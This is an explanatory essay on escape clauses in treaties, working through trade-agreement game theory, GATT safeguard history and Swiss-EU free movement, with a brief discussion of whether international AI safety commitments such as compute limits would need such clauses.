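# Escape clauses in international agreements: how they work under domestic political pressure, and whether they suit AI safety commitments

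## What escape clauses are and why treaties have them

An escape clause is a provision in an international treaty that lets a government temporarily suspend an obligation, under stated conditions, without breaking the treaty or leaving it. Almost all trade agreements have one. Several human-rights treaties have a version for public emergencies, while most arms-control treaties have none. Governments sign treaties to bind one another, and an escape clause loosens that commitment. The standard explanation for including one, which political scientists and economists developed mainly for trade, starts with domestic politics.

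Switzerland is an example of this problem. Its agreements with the European Union give EU citizens the right to live and work in the country. On 9 February 2014, 50.3 per cent of Swiss voters approved an initiative, "Stop mass immigration", to bring back quotas on immigrants from the EU. The result was a surprise, according to the World Bank's *Swiss Pass the Referendum "Stop Mass Immigration"*, because the government, most business groups and most parties had campaigned against it. The government wanted to keep the agreements but could not reconcile them with the vote. It soon told the EU that it could not sign a protocol extending free movement to Croatia, the newest member, and the European Commission retaliated.

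Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, calls this kind of failure involuntary defection. He pictures every national leader as sitting at two tables at once, one with foreign counterparts and one with the parties, agencies and interest groups at home. A government that defects involuntarily means to keep its word but cannot get the support it needs at home, whereas one that defects voluntarily breaks its word because it gains by doing so and nobody can enforce the agreement. During the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish the American Selling Price, a way of valuing certain imports that raised the duty on them, but Congress never ratified the change. Prime Minister Sato of Japan likewise failed to keep a promise on textiles he had made to President Nixon.

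Putnam thought negotiators often worried less about cheating than about whether a government could win domestic approval for its promises. At the Bonn summit of 1978, where the large Western economies traded promises on economic policy and energy, he found little concern about cheating but a great deal about whether President Carter could get his energy promises through at home. This evidence comes from one summit among allies. Putnam also conceded that cheating can be hard to tell apart from a real failure to win approval, because a government that wants to renege can blame its parliament.

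Putnam's trade cases are promises that failed at the approval stage. The Swiss vote came years after the agreement on free movement took effect, and *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) examines this later kind of trouble. In their account, each government knows how much pressure it faces today but cannot foresee the pressure of later years. A sudden fall in prices abroad may prompt an industry to lobby, a new technology may shrink a sector and its political influence, or a change in campaign-finance rules may alter whose support counts. Occasionally the pressure grows so strong that leaders who would rather keep the treaty feel forced to breach it.

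Their remedy is the escape clause, which they define as any provision that allows a country to suspend concessions it has negotiated "without violating or abrogating the terms of the agreement". The definition doesn't include a time limit, although their argument is about short suspensions after which the country resumes its commitments. It also doesn't include a penalty for using the clause, although they insist that without one, governments would invoke it constantly and make the agreement meaningless.

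Switzerland has since insisted on a safeguard clause in the package it agreed with Brussels in late 2024. The clause covers cases where immigration causes serious economic or social problems, and Swissinfo reported that the government wanted it because it expected free movement to become contentious again. The existing agreement already had such a provision, which the new package is meant to make more concrete, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the broad package of measures to deepen and expand the EU-Switzerland relationship*. Free movement did become contentious again, and on 14 June 2026 the Swiss voted on capping the population at ten million, a measure that could have ended it. They rejected the cap by about 55 to 45, a clearer margin than many analysts had expected, according to CNA's *Swiss reject population cap in referendum, avoiding EU clash and cheering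 business*. The 2014 vote had surprised observers in the opposite direction. The package itself could go to a referendum in 2027, according to Bloomberg's *Swiss Pragmatism Holds as Disputed Population Cap Rejected*.

### Other ways to loosen a treaty

Treaty drafters can leave governments some room in several ways, and the names are easy to confuse. A reservation is a statement a state makes when it signs or joins a treaty, excluding or modifying a provision as it applies to that state. A standing exception excludes some conduct from the obligation, such as measures to protect public health. One example is the security exception, which covers actions a party takes to protect its essential security. A derogation is the form an escape clause takes in human-rights treaties.

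| Device | Who may use it | For how long | What happens to the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape clause | Any party that meets the stated conditions | A limited period | It stays in force; the party suspends an obligation and later resumes it |
| Derogation | A state that has declared a public emergency | While the emergency lasts | It stays in force; some rights are suspended, and others bind throughout |
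| Reservation | A single state, on signing or joining | Until the state takes it back | It stays in force, with altered terms for that state |
| Standing exception | Any party whose conduct falls under it | As long as the reason holds | It stays in force, and the conduct was never a breach |
| Renegotiation | The parties together | Until they change the terms again | Its terms change |
| Expiry date | No one; it takes effect by itself | For good, unless the parties extend the treaty | It ends for everybody |
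| Withdrawal | Any one party, usually after giving notice | For good, unless the party rejoins | It continues among the remaining parties; a two-party treaty ends |

Renegotiation and expiry dates are the closest alternatives to escape clauses, because they too let governments adjust to events that nobody predicted. Rosendorff and Milner believe that drafters choose them less often because both are more burdensome. They give little evidence for this beyond the similar opinion of the legal scholar Alan Sykes. They also acknowledge a rival view from the political scientist Barbara Koremenos, who has argued that a treaty with a fixed term and planned renegotiation is easier to conclude because no party has to accept a bad division of the gains permanently. Escape clauses are probably better for temporary pressure that affects one government at a time, which doesn't justify reopening the whole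 text, while renegotiation is probably better for lasting changes that affect everyone, when a temporary suspension would only postpone the new bargain.

### When a treaty provides no way out

If a treaty has none of these devices, governments fall back on the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies the general rules. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, quotes the three most important articles. Article 54 lets a party leave, or the parties end the treaty, either as the treaty's provisions allow or at any time if all the parties consent. Article 56 covers treaties with no provision on ending or leaving, such as the Charter of the United Nations. A party may withdraw from one of these only if the parties can be shown to have intended that possibility or if the nature of the treaty implies it. Article 57 allows temporary suspension on the same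 terms as Article 54.

That leaves Article 62, on a fundamental change of circumstances. It applies only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the extent of the obligations they still have to perform. Domestic pressure of the Swiss kind would hardly qualify. After the 2014 vote, Switzerland's obligations to the EU were the same as before, and meeting them had only become politically harder. A government in that position, with no escape clause to rely on, must get the other parties' consent or breach the treaty.

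### How the trade clause began

The trade version of the escape clause started as an American demand. In the 1930s and 1940s the United States lowered its tariffs through agreements made under the Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act, which let the president negotiate duties. The 1942 agreement with Mexico let a party withdraw a concession if unforeseen developments, together with the concession itself, had increased imports and damaged a domestic industry. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond 2017) recounts that when the Act came up for renewal in 1945, Congress pressed President Truman to put an escape clause in every future agreement. An executive order of February 1947 then set up a domestic procedure, directing the US Tariff Commission to investigate the facts and recommend action to the president, according to the USITC, the Commission's successor.

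In October 1947 the United States and its partners concluded the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization. GATT's Article XIX closely resembles the American clause. Rosendorff and Milner date the world's first safeguard clause to 1947. That date fits the domestic procedure and Article XIX, but the Mexican agreement is five years older.

This sequence fits their claim that escape clauses make agreements easier to conclude, since the legislature asked for the clause while it was deciding whether to let the president keep cutting tariffs. They also claim that many trade agreements would never have been politically viable without one, relying largely on the judgement of other trade scholars. They give no example of a negotiation that collapsed because it lacked a clause, which would have been stronger evidence.

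The United States was the first government to invoke Article XIX, over women's hats. Imports of fur felt hats and hat bodies had risen substantially between 1948 and 1950, and the Tariff Commission recommended withdrawing the tariff concession on hats worth more than $9 and up to $24 a dozen. Truman did so from 1 December 1950, in a proclamation published by the Truman Library. Czechoslovakia complained, and GATT members set up a working party. The WTO's *Assured Life of Tariff Concessions with regard to Article XIX* records that its members, apart from the two disputants' representatives, accepted that American officials in 1947 could not reasonably have foreseen how far a change in fashion would affect competition. They found no conclusive evidence of a breach, but reminded the United States that the article was for emergencies and that action under it should be of limited duration. The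 United States compensated France and Italy, and the withdrawal lasted until a renegotiation replaced it in June 1956. An emergency suspension had thus lasted five and a half years and ended as a permanent change of terms, so the rows of the table above overlap more in practice than the table suggests.

### Why the other parties put up with it

Apart from Czechoslovakia's complaint, the hat affair did the treaty no visible harm. One game-theoretic explanation of why governments tolerate such conduct begins with the Prisoners' Dilemma. Suppose two governments have promised each other low tariffs. With invented numbers, each gets 3 a year if both keep the promise and 2 if both break it. If only one breaks it, that government gets 4 and the other gets 1. In any single year, each government does better by breaking the promise, whatever the other does, so both break it and get 2 instead of 3.

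The calculation changes when governments deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose that after any breach the other side never cooperates again. A government that cheats gains 1 this year and loses 1 in every later year. If it values next year's gains at nine-tenths of this year's (a discount factor of 0.9), the future losses are worth 9 to it today, more than the 1 it gains, so it keeps the promise. Economists call such an agreement self-enforcing because it needs no court or police force. Putnam likewise argues that players who expect to meet again have much less reason to cheat.

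If domestic pressure raises the value of breaking the promise from 4 to 14 for one year, the government gains 11 by the breach and loses 9, so it breaks the treaty. The pressure is gone by the next year, but both governments are stuck at 2 permanently, though each would prefer the old bargain. A milder punishment could let cooperation resume after a few years. George Downs and David Rocke, whose work Rosendorff and Milner discuss, studied agreements of this kind and found that shorter punishments come with less cooperation. Rosendorff and Milner propose instead that a government under unusual pressure should openly suspend its obligation, accept a penalty agreed beforehand, and resume compliance in the next period. Its partners do not retaliate, because they may want to do the same one day.

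### Uncertainty as the reason for flexibility

Their article belonged to a larger project, Rational Design, whose contributors tried to explain why international institutions differ so much in form. One of its conjectures, which generalises the argument above, is that governments will build more flexibility into an agreement the less they can foresee about the future. In the project's closing review, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001, *Rational Design*) counted eight case studies, of which five supported the conjecture and none contradicted it, though I would not put much weight on that count.

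The editors asked contributors to take up only the conjectures that bore on their cases, and they warn that cases where uncertainty and flexibility both appear can make the link between them look stronger than it is. One of the studies, by Rosendorff and Milner, supports the conjecture mainly with a formal model and leaves systematic testing to others.

Escape clauses are common in trade and exchange-rate agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces and most of the SALT agreements on strategic arms have none, although some of them allow withdrawal after notice and some have a fixed term. Rosendorff and Milner attribute this to calmer domestic politics, because interest groups take less part in arms control and the military, the most important constituency, often helps to negotiate the text. The difference may also reflect how much harm a suspension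 can do. A year of extra tariffs on hats does limited damage to a trading partner, whereas a year of unrestricted missile building could leave a rival exposed long after the suspension ended.

An agreement on AI safety would raise the same question. It might oblige states to keep training runs under a compute limit, test powerful models before release, or report large training runs and accidents to one another. Finke considers a compute limit signed by the NATO countries and China. He assumes that the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. He also expects their views of AI's risks and benefits to shift faster than in other areas of policy, so they would want a plausible way out before signing. He is mainly concerned with pressure from abroad, if a state outside the agreement acquires enough chips to catch up. He suggests that this might count as a fundamental change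 of circumstances under Article 62, but the article excludes changes that the parties foresaw, and negotiators familiar with his paper would have foreseen this one. Pressure could also build at home, from companies that the limit holds back or voters who had been promised growth. Reporting duties would probably provoke less domestic pressure than a compute limit, since they are much easier to comply with. How well the reasoning from trade applies depends on whether a compute limit would face the domestic politics of a tariff promise, with organised industries and sudden surges of pressure, or those of a missile treaty.

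## How a clause keeps a treaty alive under domestic pressure

The case for escape clauses in trade rests on a formal model, which Rosendorff and Milner built to work out when a government under pressure would rather pay to stay in a treaty than break it. In the model, two countries trade a single good, and each has one firm that makes it. Every period (a year, say) each government sets a tariff, t at home and t* abroad. The home government's payoff for the year is

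W(t, t*) = CS(t) + γ·Π(t, t*) + t·M(t)

CS is consumer surplus, the gap between what buyers would pay for the good and what they do pay, and it shrinks as the home tariff rises. Π is the home firm's profit. It rises when the home tariff goes up, because the firm faces less foreign competition, and falls when the foreign tariff goes up, because the firm exports less. The last term is tariff revenue, the tariff multiplied by imports M. As the tariff rises, revenue first grows and then falls, because a high enough tariff greatly reduces the imports it taxes. The government wants all three because consumers vote and firms contribute money and support.

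The model represents domestic politics with γ (gamma), the weight each government puts on its firm's profit. γ takes a new random value each year, independently in each country. A high γ means that the industry is unusually powerful that year. Each government knows its own γ for the current year, but not its partner's or either country's future values.

A treaty in this model is a pair of low tariffs, chosen to maximize the sum of the two governments' payoffs. If both governments keep to it, each gets P. If both abandon it and set whatever tariffs suit them, each gets N. A government that raises its tariff while its partner complies gets D, and the partner gets S. Since D > P > N > S, this is again a Prisoners' Dilemma. The temptation to cheat, B = D − P, grows with γ.

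### When the treaty has no clause

Suppose again that any breach ends the treaty for good, so that a government that cheats gains B this year and loses P − N, on average, in every later one. With a discount factor δ, a gain of 1 in every future year is worth δ/(1 − δ) today. A government therefore complies only while B is smaller than δ/(1 − δ) × (P − N). For the treaty to last, this has to hold even in the worst year, when B is at its maximum. Rearranged, the condition is what Rosendorff and Milner call Lemma 1:

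δ > max B / (P − N + max B)

Whether a treaty can last forever depends on the strongest domestic pressure it will face, not on the pressure in an ordinary year. If one year in a hundred brings a temptation to break the treaty that the future benefits of keeping it cannot outweigh, that year eventually comes and the treaty ends.

### Paying to escape

In the model, the escape clause lets a government raise its tariff if it gives up an amount k of its payoff, which leaves it with D − k if its partner is complying. The partner gets S, as it would if the government had cheated, but the treaty continues.

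Each government's choice depends on whether k, the price of escaping, is above a ceiling, K. At K, a government would be indifferent between escaping and returning next year and breaking the treaty forever. If k is no higher than K, the government complies when the temptation B is smaller than k, since escaping would cost more than it brings, and pays k to escape when B is larger. If k is above K, it complies when B is below K and breaks the treaty without paying when B is above K. If its partner has ever broken the treaty without paying, it never cooperates again.

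Two governments following this rule are in a Nash equilibrium (Proposition 1), meaning that neither can do better by changing its behaviour alone. This is because a government never loses more than the smaller of B and k by staying in the treaty. However strong the pressure, it can stay in by paying k. The clause thus replaces the maximum temptation, which nobody controls, with k, which the negotiators can choose.

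### A worked example

Suppose each government values a year of conflict at 0 and a year of cooperation at 2, with a discount factor of 0.8. In a normal year, a government would gain 1 by cheating. In a severe year, which occurs at random in each country one year in ten on average, it would gain 15 and its partner would lose 16.

Without a clause, a discount factor of 0.8 makes future cooperation worth 0.8/0.2 × 2 = 8. That outweighs a temptation of 1 but not one of 15, so the treaty collapses in the first severe year. Lemma 1 gives the same result, since the treaty would survive that year only if the discount factor exceeded 15/17, or about 0.88.

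With a clause, a government escapes in one year out of ten, gaining 15 − k, and its partner escapes in one year out of ten, costing it 16. An average year is therefore worth

2 + 0.1 × (15 − k) − 0.1 × 16 = 1.9 − 0.1k

and the whole future is worth four times that. In a severe year the government pays as long as k is no more than 4 × (1.9 − 0.1k), which works out at about 5.4. The price must also exceed 1, or governments would escape in ordinary years too. The treaty survives if k lies between 1 and about 5.4.

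At a price of 5, below the ceiling, a government in a severe year gets 17 − 5 = 12 now and a future worth 5.6. The total of 17.6 is more than the 17 it would get by breaking the treaty, so it pays. At a price of 6, above the ceiling, it would get 11 now and a future worth 5.2. The total of 16.2 is less than 17, so it breaks the treaty.

The calculation leaves out years in which both governments escape. If those years count as ordinary conflict, the ceiling on the price stays at 5.4 but the floor becomes 2.3. In a calm year, a government doesn't know whether its partner is about to escape. If the partner does, a government that complied gets −14, while one that also escaped gets 0 minus the price. Before the price is subtracted, escaping in a calm year therefore gains a government 1 with probability 0.9 and 14 with probability 0.1, an average of 2.3, so the price must be higher than that to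 deter it. The table shows the treaty's value to each government, summed over all years, with later years discounted.

| Price of escaping | In a calm year | In a severe year | Value of the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Escapes | Escapes | 0 |
| 3 | Complies | Escapes and pays | 7.95 |
| 5 | Complies | Escapes and pays | 6.95 |
| 6 | Complies | Breaks the treaty | 5.37 |
| No clause | Complies | Breaks the treaty | 5.37 |

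A treaty without a clause lasts about five years on average here. If an outside power could force both governments to comply every year, the treaty would be worth 10. Without such a power the governments lose part of that value, and a clause with a price of 3 recovers a little more than half of the loss.

Rosendorff and Milner go further and claim that the clause can sustain cooperation at any discount factor, however little governments care about the future. This is too strong, because they define escaping as a form of cooperation. A treaty with almost no penalty for escaping would therefore count as cooperation, even though both governments would escape every year and charge the same tariffs as in open conflict. Their proof also mistakenly counts the value of cooperation from the current year but the value of conflict from the next. If both are counted from the next year, cooperation in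 the example requires a discount factor of at least 0.58. That is still well below the 0.88 required without a clause, and the main result stands.

### How high the price should be

The model has an opening stage in which the governments negotiate k. They are identical, so they want the same thing, the price that makes the treaty most valuable:

V(k) = [p²P + p(1 − p)(S + D) + (1 − p)²N − (1 − p)k] / (1 − δ)

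Here p is the chance that a government complies in a given year, and it rises with k. The terms cover years in which both governments comply, years in which one escapes, years in which both escape, and the payments. By Proposition 2, the governments choose the k that maximises V, or the ceiling K if that k is above it.

Raising the price of using the clause makes escapes rarer but more expensive. In the example, temptation takes only two values, so once the price is above 2.3, raising it further deters no one else and only makes escapes more expensive. The best price is therefore just over 2.3. With a realistic spread of temptations, each increase would deter a few more doubtful uses, and the best price would be somewhere higher in the range.

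Rosendorff and Milner call this a trade-off between rigidity and stability. If a clause is easy to use, the treaty never collapses but governments often suspend it, whereas if the clause is too burdensome to use, they observe the treaty strictly until it breaks. As evidence, they note that governments used GATT's burdensome safeguard far less than easier forms of protection. They also look at exchange rates. Under the Bretton Woods system, which fixed the main currencies against one another after the Second World War, a country could devalue if it faced a "fundamental disequilibrium", a term nobody could define. Rosendorff and Milner believe this vagueness led to frequent use and limited cooperation. Europe's Exchange Rate Mechanism, which kept currencies within agreed bands, also permitted realignments but became stricter about them as monetary union approached, and Britain and Italy left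 it in 1992.

The European case is the better example, although high German interest rates after reunification were also straining the system. Bretton Woods is a doubtful example of a clause that was too easy to use, because economists more often complain that governments waited too long to devalue. Neither case comes with a measure of how hard escape was, so they illustrate the trade-off but don't really test it.

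### What the institution has to know

When a government raises its tariff, its partner suffers the same loss whether the government is using the escape clause or cheating. The partner is supposed to tolerate an escape but punish cheating forever, so it needs to know whether the government accepted the penalty for using the clause.

An international institution only has to check that an escaping government has paid and tell the others. Nobody has to measure the pressure on the government, because a government with little to gain from escaping would not pay. Nobody has to force it to pay either, because in a severe year paying and returning is worth more to the government than leaving (17.6 against 17 in the example). Rosendorff and Milner compare this to the Law Merchant of medieval Europe, under which judges kept track of which traders had cheated and not made amends, so that other traders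 knew whom to avoid.

How easily other countries can check the burden of using an escape clause depends on the form the burden takes. If a government compensates its partner by lowering some other tariff, the partner can see this for itself, and only third countries need to be told. Rosendorff and Milner also count the expense of filing a case and the industry restructuring plans that governments sometimes have to adopt. An outsider would find it much harder to tell whether a restructuring plan has burdened a government at all.

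In the model, nobody receives the payment that the escaping government makes. In trade, compensation benefits the partner. In the example, giving the payment to the partner would raise the ceiling from 5.4 to about 7.6. Each government would then expect to receive as much as it pays over the years, so the treaty would be worth more and a government would pay more to keep it. This is a good reason to prefer compensation to a fine or a bureaucratic hurdle.

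### The comparison with breach of contract

Rosendorff and Milner say their argument has much in common with the legal theory of efficient breach. On that theory, the law should let a party break a contract and pay damages when that party gains more from the breach than the other loses. Suppose a farmer has promised grain to a mill, and a town short of food offers him 50 more than the mill agreed to pay. If the mill would lose only 20 by buying elsewhere, the farmer can sell to the town, pay the mill 20 and still gain 30, while the mill loses nothing.

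The comparison fits only in part. In the model, the treaty tariffs already maximise the two governments' combined payoffs, so an escape always harms the partner at least as much as it benefits the government that escapes. In the example, the escaping government gains 15 and its partner loses 16. A judge applying the theory would set damages at 16, and no government would escape. But 16 is three times the ceiling, and a government facing that penalty would break the treaty instead. Without a court to enforce it, the penalty has to be well below the harm done. The partner accepts this because it would otherwise lose the treaty, so the justification is not efficiency.

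*Optimal Design of Trade Agreements in the Presence of Renegotiation* (Maggi and Staiger 2011) comes closer to the legal theory. It compares a liability rule, under which a government may break its promise if it pays a set amount of compensation, with a property rule, under which it must first get its partner's agreement. The model assumes that compensation between governments is wasteful, as it usually is when it takes the form of changes to other tariffs. The liability rule is better when there is a lot of uncertainty about how much the governments will jointly gain from free trade, and the property rule is better when there is little. Uncertainty is therefore again the reason to let a government break its promise in return for set compensation, even though this model rests on different assumptions.

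### Shorter punishments instead of a price

A treaty can also be designed to withstand occasional domestic pressure without an escape clause. Downs and Rocke (1995), in *Optimal Imperfection?*, see GATT's weak enforcement as a way of coping with interest groups that demand protection only from time to time. Under the limited punishments they studied, a government facing severe pressure in a given year breaks the treaty, waits out the penalty and then returns to compliance.

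Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, estimated how much cooperation is lost when punishment is this mild. They calculated how long a punishment would have to last to sustain tariff cuts of various sizes, starting from tariffs of 100 per cent and with a discount factor of 0.95. A 5 per cent cut needed two periods of punishment. Even the threat of endless punishment could sustain a cut of only about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits as the treaty becomes more ambitious.

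In the worked example, the shortest punishment that still deters cheating in calm years is three years of conflict. A treaty enforced this way is worth 6.89 to each government, compared with 5.37 if a breach ends the treaty for good and 7.95 with a clause priced at 3. Under the short punishment, each severe year leads to three years of lost cooperation for both countries, while the clause limits the loss to one bad year and a payment. The clause can also reserve the harshest punishment for a government that doesn't pay. The numbers are invented, and a high enough price would reverse the ranking, but the advantage of continuing to cooperate after a severe year holds more generally.

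An escape clause with a set price requires governments to agree on that price and verify payment. The short punishments that Downs and Rocke describe require neither. For governments that could never settle these terms, a few years of retaliation may be the only workable escape clause.

### Whether a clause makes negotiation easier

So far the governments have already had a treaty to keep. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that they first have to choose one from many possible treaties, and that they disagree about which is best. He models the choice as a war of attrition. There are two possible deals, x and y, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the first country prefers x while the second prefers y. Each holds out in the hope that the other will give in. Meanwhile both go without a treaty, at a cost of c₁ and c₂ per year. If they don't settle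 at once, the average wait is

(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

where r is the discount rate, which is low when governments care a great deal about the future. With x = 1, y = 0, both costs at 5 and a discount rate of 10 per cent, the average wait is one year. Halving the discount rate to 5 per cent doubles it to two years.

This complicates the usual theory of cooperation, because governments that care about the future are better at keeping treaties but also have more reason to hold out for good terms, since they will live with those terms for longer. Fearon mentions the Kennedy Round, in which negotiators made the decisive concessions only when the American president's authority to negotiate was about to expire in 1967. But he notes that some equilibria in his model involve less delay, and that bargaining theory gives no clear answer when governments can offer compromises between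 the two deals.

Rosendorff and Milner reply that escape clauses weaken this effect for two reasons. A government that can suspend a concession later doesn't have to fight so hard over it now. And since nobody knows which governments will come under pressure, each one negotiates without knowing whether it will benefit from the clause.

Both reasons are plausible, but the model doesn't establish them. Its two governments are identical and bargain only over k, so they have nothing to disagree about. To prove that a clause makes agreements easier to reach, Rosendorff and Milner show that a treaty with a clause can survive at more discount factors than one without, but that is a result about keeping treaties, not reaching them. A clause could even make agreements harder to reach, because if it makes a treaty last longer, then by Fearon's reasoning governments have more to gain from holding out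 for better terms, including a better k. Rosendorff and Milner note that unequal countries would disagree about k. A government that industries can easily capture would want a low k, and a government that can resist them would want a high one. They leave that negotiation for later work.

### Where the model is weakest

The model assumes that the pressures on the two countries are independent, although a world recession would affect both at once. Rosendorff and Milner say that linking these pressures would not change their central result. In the example, any price between 1 and about 5.1 would still keep the treaty alive even if severe years always hit both countries together.

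The assumption that pressure passes is a more serious problem. Each year's γ is a fresh draw, so a government that escapes this year is no more likely than any other to need the clause next year. But real pressure often lasts for years. An industry that has lost its market to foreign competitors may demand protection for a decade, and the American suspension over fur felt hats ran for more than five years. In the example, a government under permanent severe pressure would pay 3 every year to gain 15. Its partner would get −14 every year and would do better to end the treaty. To prevent this, the price must rise with repeated use, or the treaty must limit how long a suspension may last.

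In the model, each country also has only one firm, which sells at home and abroad, so the same company enjoys the protection and suffers any loss of exports. When there are many industries, escape clauses in trade agreements benefit *import-competing* industries, which face foreign rivals at home, and burden those that depend on exports, according to *The Domestic Politics of Institutional Design*. A government that compensates its partner by lowering another tariff therefore relieves one lobby but angers another, and it may find k hardest to bear just when it most needs the clause.

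Finally, the model is inconsistent about what governments know. The treaty tariffs depend on the pressure in both countries, but each government can see only its own. Rosendorff and Milner define those tariffs as if both pressures were known and do not explain how governments would set them when they are not. A government could overstate its pressure to obtain a higher permitted tariff. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2004) centres its model on this problem.

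### Later versions

*Stability and Rigidity* (Rosendorff 2005) applies the same reasoning to courts. It argues that the World Trade Organization's procedure for settling disputes, though much stricter than GATT's, made the trade rules more flexible. A government under unusual pressure can break a rule, go through the procedure and return to compliance, much as if it had used an escape clause. In Rosendorff's model, this reduces cooperation in any given year but also makes the whole system less likely to break down. This suggests that a treaty may contain a kind of escape clause without calling it one, as long as the penalty for a breach is limited and the offender can return to compliance.

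Rosendorff and Milner hold the ambition of the treaty fixed and vary only the penalty for leaving it temporarily. Johns (2014), in *Depth versus rigidity in the design of international trade agreements*, varies both. In her model, full compliance becomes less likely as a treaty requires deeper cooperation and more likely as it becomes more rigid, but both changes make the treaty less stable. A treaty that has a lot of one therefore has less room for the other. Johns expects that, for a given benefit from free trade, deep agreements will be flexible and shallow ones rigid.

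## How a treaty can stop governments from exaggerating the pressure they face

In Rosendorff and Milner's model, every government faces the same penalty for invoking the clause, so nobody has to know how much pressure a government is under. Choosing the right tariff is harder. Ideally a treaty would allow a higher tariff to a government with a stronger lobby, but only that government knows how strong its lobby is, so it can exaggerate. Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, accept that other countries can see that a government is under pressure, but argue that they cannot verify how much. For example, everyone knew that American textile workers would suffer when the old textile quotas ended in 2004, but China could not tell how heavily this weighed on the US government.

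As before, γ is the weight that a government puts on its industry's profit. The partner sees the tariff but never γ. The table gives a few values from their formulas, on a scale where 0 is free trade and 100 is a tariff that stops all trade.

| Weight on the industry's profit (γ) | Tariff the government would choose alone | Best tariff for the two countries together |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 30 | 0 |
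| 1.35 | 61 | 43 |
| 1.6 | 85 | 77 |
| 1.7 | 95 | 92 |

A government acting alone always sets its tariff too high, because it ignores the loss to foreign exporters. Even with no special concern for its industry (γ = 1), it sets a tariff of 30, because a tariff lowers the price that foreigners receive.

A tariff binding is a maximum. Bagwell and Staiger show that governments do better with a maximum than with a promise to charge one exact tariff (Proposition 1), because a government under little pressure then chooses to charge less. If γ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1 and 1.7, the best binding is 85, which restrains only the one in seven governments with γ above 1.6.

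### Why a clause that costs nothing is worthless

Suppose the treaty has two bindings, 60 for normal years and 85 for governments under heavy pressure. A government with γ = 1.4 would like to charge about 65, so it claims to be under heavy pressure and charges that amount under the higher binding. Every government that the lower binding would have restrained makes the same claim, and the others would have charged less than 60 anyway. The lower binding therefore has no effect, and the treaty works as if it had a single binding of 85. By Proposition 4, an escape clause that governments can use without giving anything up cannot improve on the best single binding.

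The partner can't punish exaggeration because it looks exactly like honest use of the clause. A tariff above 85 would be an open breach, and the partner could respond by ending cooperation, but a tariff of 65 is what an honest government with the same preferences would also charge. So the treaty has to make the false claim unprofitable.

The result assumes that the partner cannot verify the pressure and that the higher binding is a maximum, so a government that exaggerates can still charge exactly the tariff it wants. If either assumption fails, a second binding can be useful.

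### Holding the government to an exact tariff

A treaty can discourage exaggeration by requiring a government that invokes the clause to charge exactly the higher tariff. Suppose the normal binding is 85 and the escape tariff is exactly 95. In this model, a government's loss depends on how far the tariff is from the one it wants, in either direction. A government that wants 88 would rather stay at 85 than charge 95, while one that wants 93 would rather charge 95. Only governments under enough pressure therefore invoke the clause, and nobody has to investigate them.

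But the tariff of 95 is too high. Even under the greatest possible pressure, the best tariff for the two countries together is 92, and it is lower for most of the governments that escape. On average, these governments end up further from the jointly best tariff than if they had stayed at 85. Bagwell and Staiger claim only that the device may help when governments are too impatient to sustain the best single binding, because it reduces the temptation to cheat in the years when that temptation is greatest.

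GATT never required exact tariffs. But Bagwell and Staiger suggest that discretion may impose a similar burden, because a government that has escaped its binding may give in to its industry and protect it more than the government would have wanted beforehand. They cite a study by Staiger and Tabellini, who compared the tariffs the United States negotiated in the Tokyo Round of trade talks with those it set under the escape clause, and found the escape-clause tariffs excessive by that standard.

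### Paying the partner

A payment to the partner works better, at least in theory. In Proposition 5, each government may choose any tariff from a schedule and pays its partner more for a higher tariff. If governments are patient enough, they then charge the jointly best tariff every year, whatever the pressure.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to raise its tariff by one more point. If the extra payment equals the harm that this point does to the partner, the government raises the tariff only when its own gain is larger than the payment, which is also when the two countries gain together. Bagwell and Staiger derive the payment schedule from the condition that no government should profit by misreporting its pressure, but in their model this leads to the same payments. If the lowest possible γ is 1, the payment equals the partner's entire loss compared with free trade.

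In the previous section's worked example, full compensation was too expensive, because a government in a severe year would have broken the treaty rather than pay it. Unlike that example, this model allows tariffs to rise with pressure when this benefits the two countries together, so using the escape clause is sometimes worth paying full compensation. The partner also receives the money, so the payments don't reduce the value of the treaty. Patience still matters, because a government can now cheat in two ways, by setting tariffs too high and by refusing to pay.

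Cash payments of this kind have never been part of GATT or WTO practice. Bagwell and Staiger see voluntary export restraints as a substitute, because the exporting country limited its own sales and its firms kept the resulting higher price. Their result somewhat favors GATT's tolerance of these arrangements over the WTO's ban. The right to compensation or retaliation may serve the same purpose as cash, but the WTO suspended it for the first three years of a safeguard that meets certain conditions. The WTO replaced it with a waiting rule, which bars a government from protecting an industry again for as long as the last safeguard lasted.

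### Having to wait

Under a waiting rule, a government that invokes the clause this year cannot invoke it next year. It pays nothing, but it may badly want to use the clause then.

Suppose that each year invoking the clause would bring a government some gain between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely, and that the discount factor is 0.9. Without a waiting rule it invokes the clause every year, even for a tiny gain. With a wait of one year, it does so only if this year's gain is at least x, where

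x = 0.9 × (chance that next year's gain is above x) × (average amount by which it is above x)

The last term counts only the excess over x because using the clause next year would block the year after. This gives an x of about 2.5. Next year's gain is above 2.5 three times out of four, and when it is, the average excess is 3.75; 0.9 × 0.75 × 3.75 is again about 2.5. With this one-year wait, the government uses the clause in about 43 per cent of years. With a three-year wait, it would use the clause only for gains above about 4.2, and would do so in about 21 per cent of years. Negotiators can therefore adjust how readily governments use the clause by changing the length of the wait.

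Bagwell and Staiger study a wait of one period. Their condition has the same form, with pressure in place of the gain:

γ* = γ₀ + δ × (1 − H(γ*)) × (E* − γ*)

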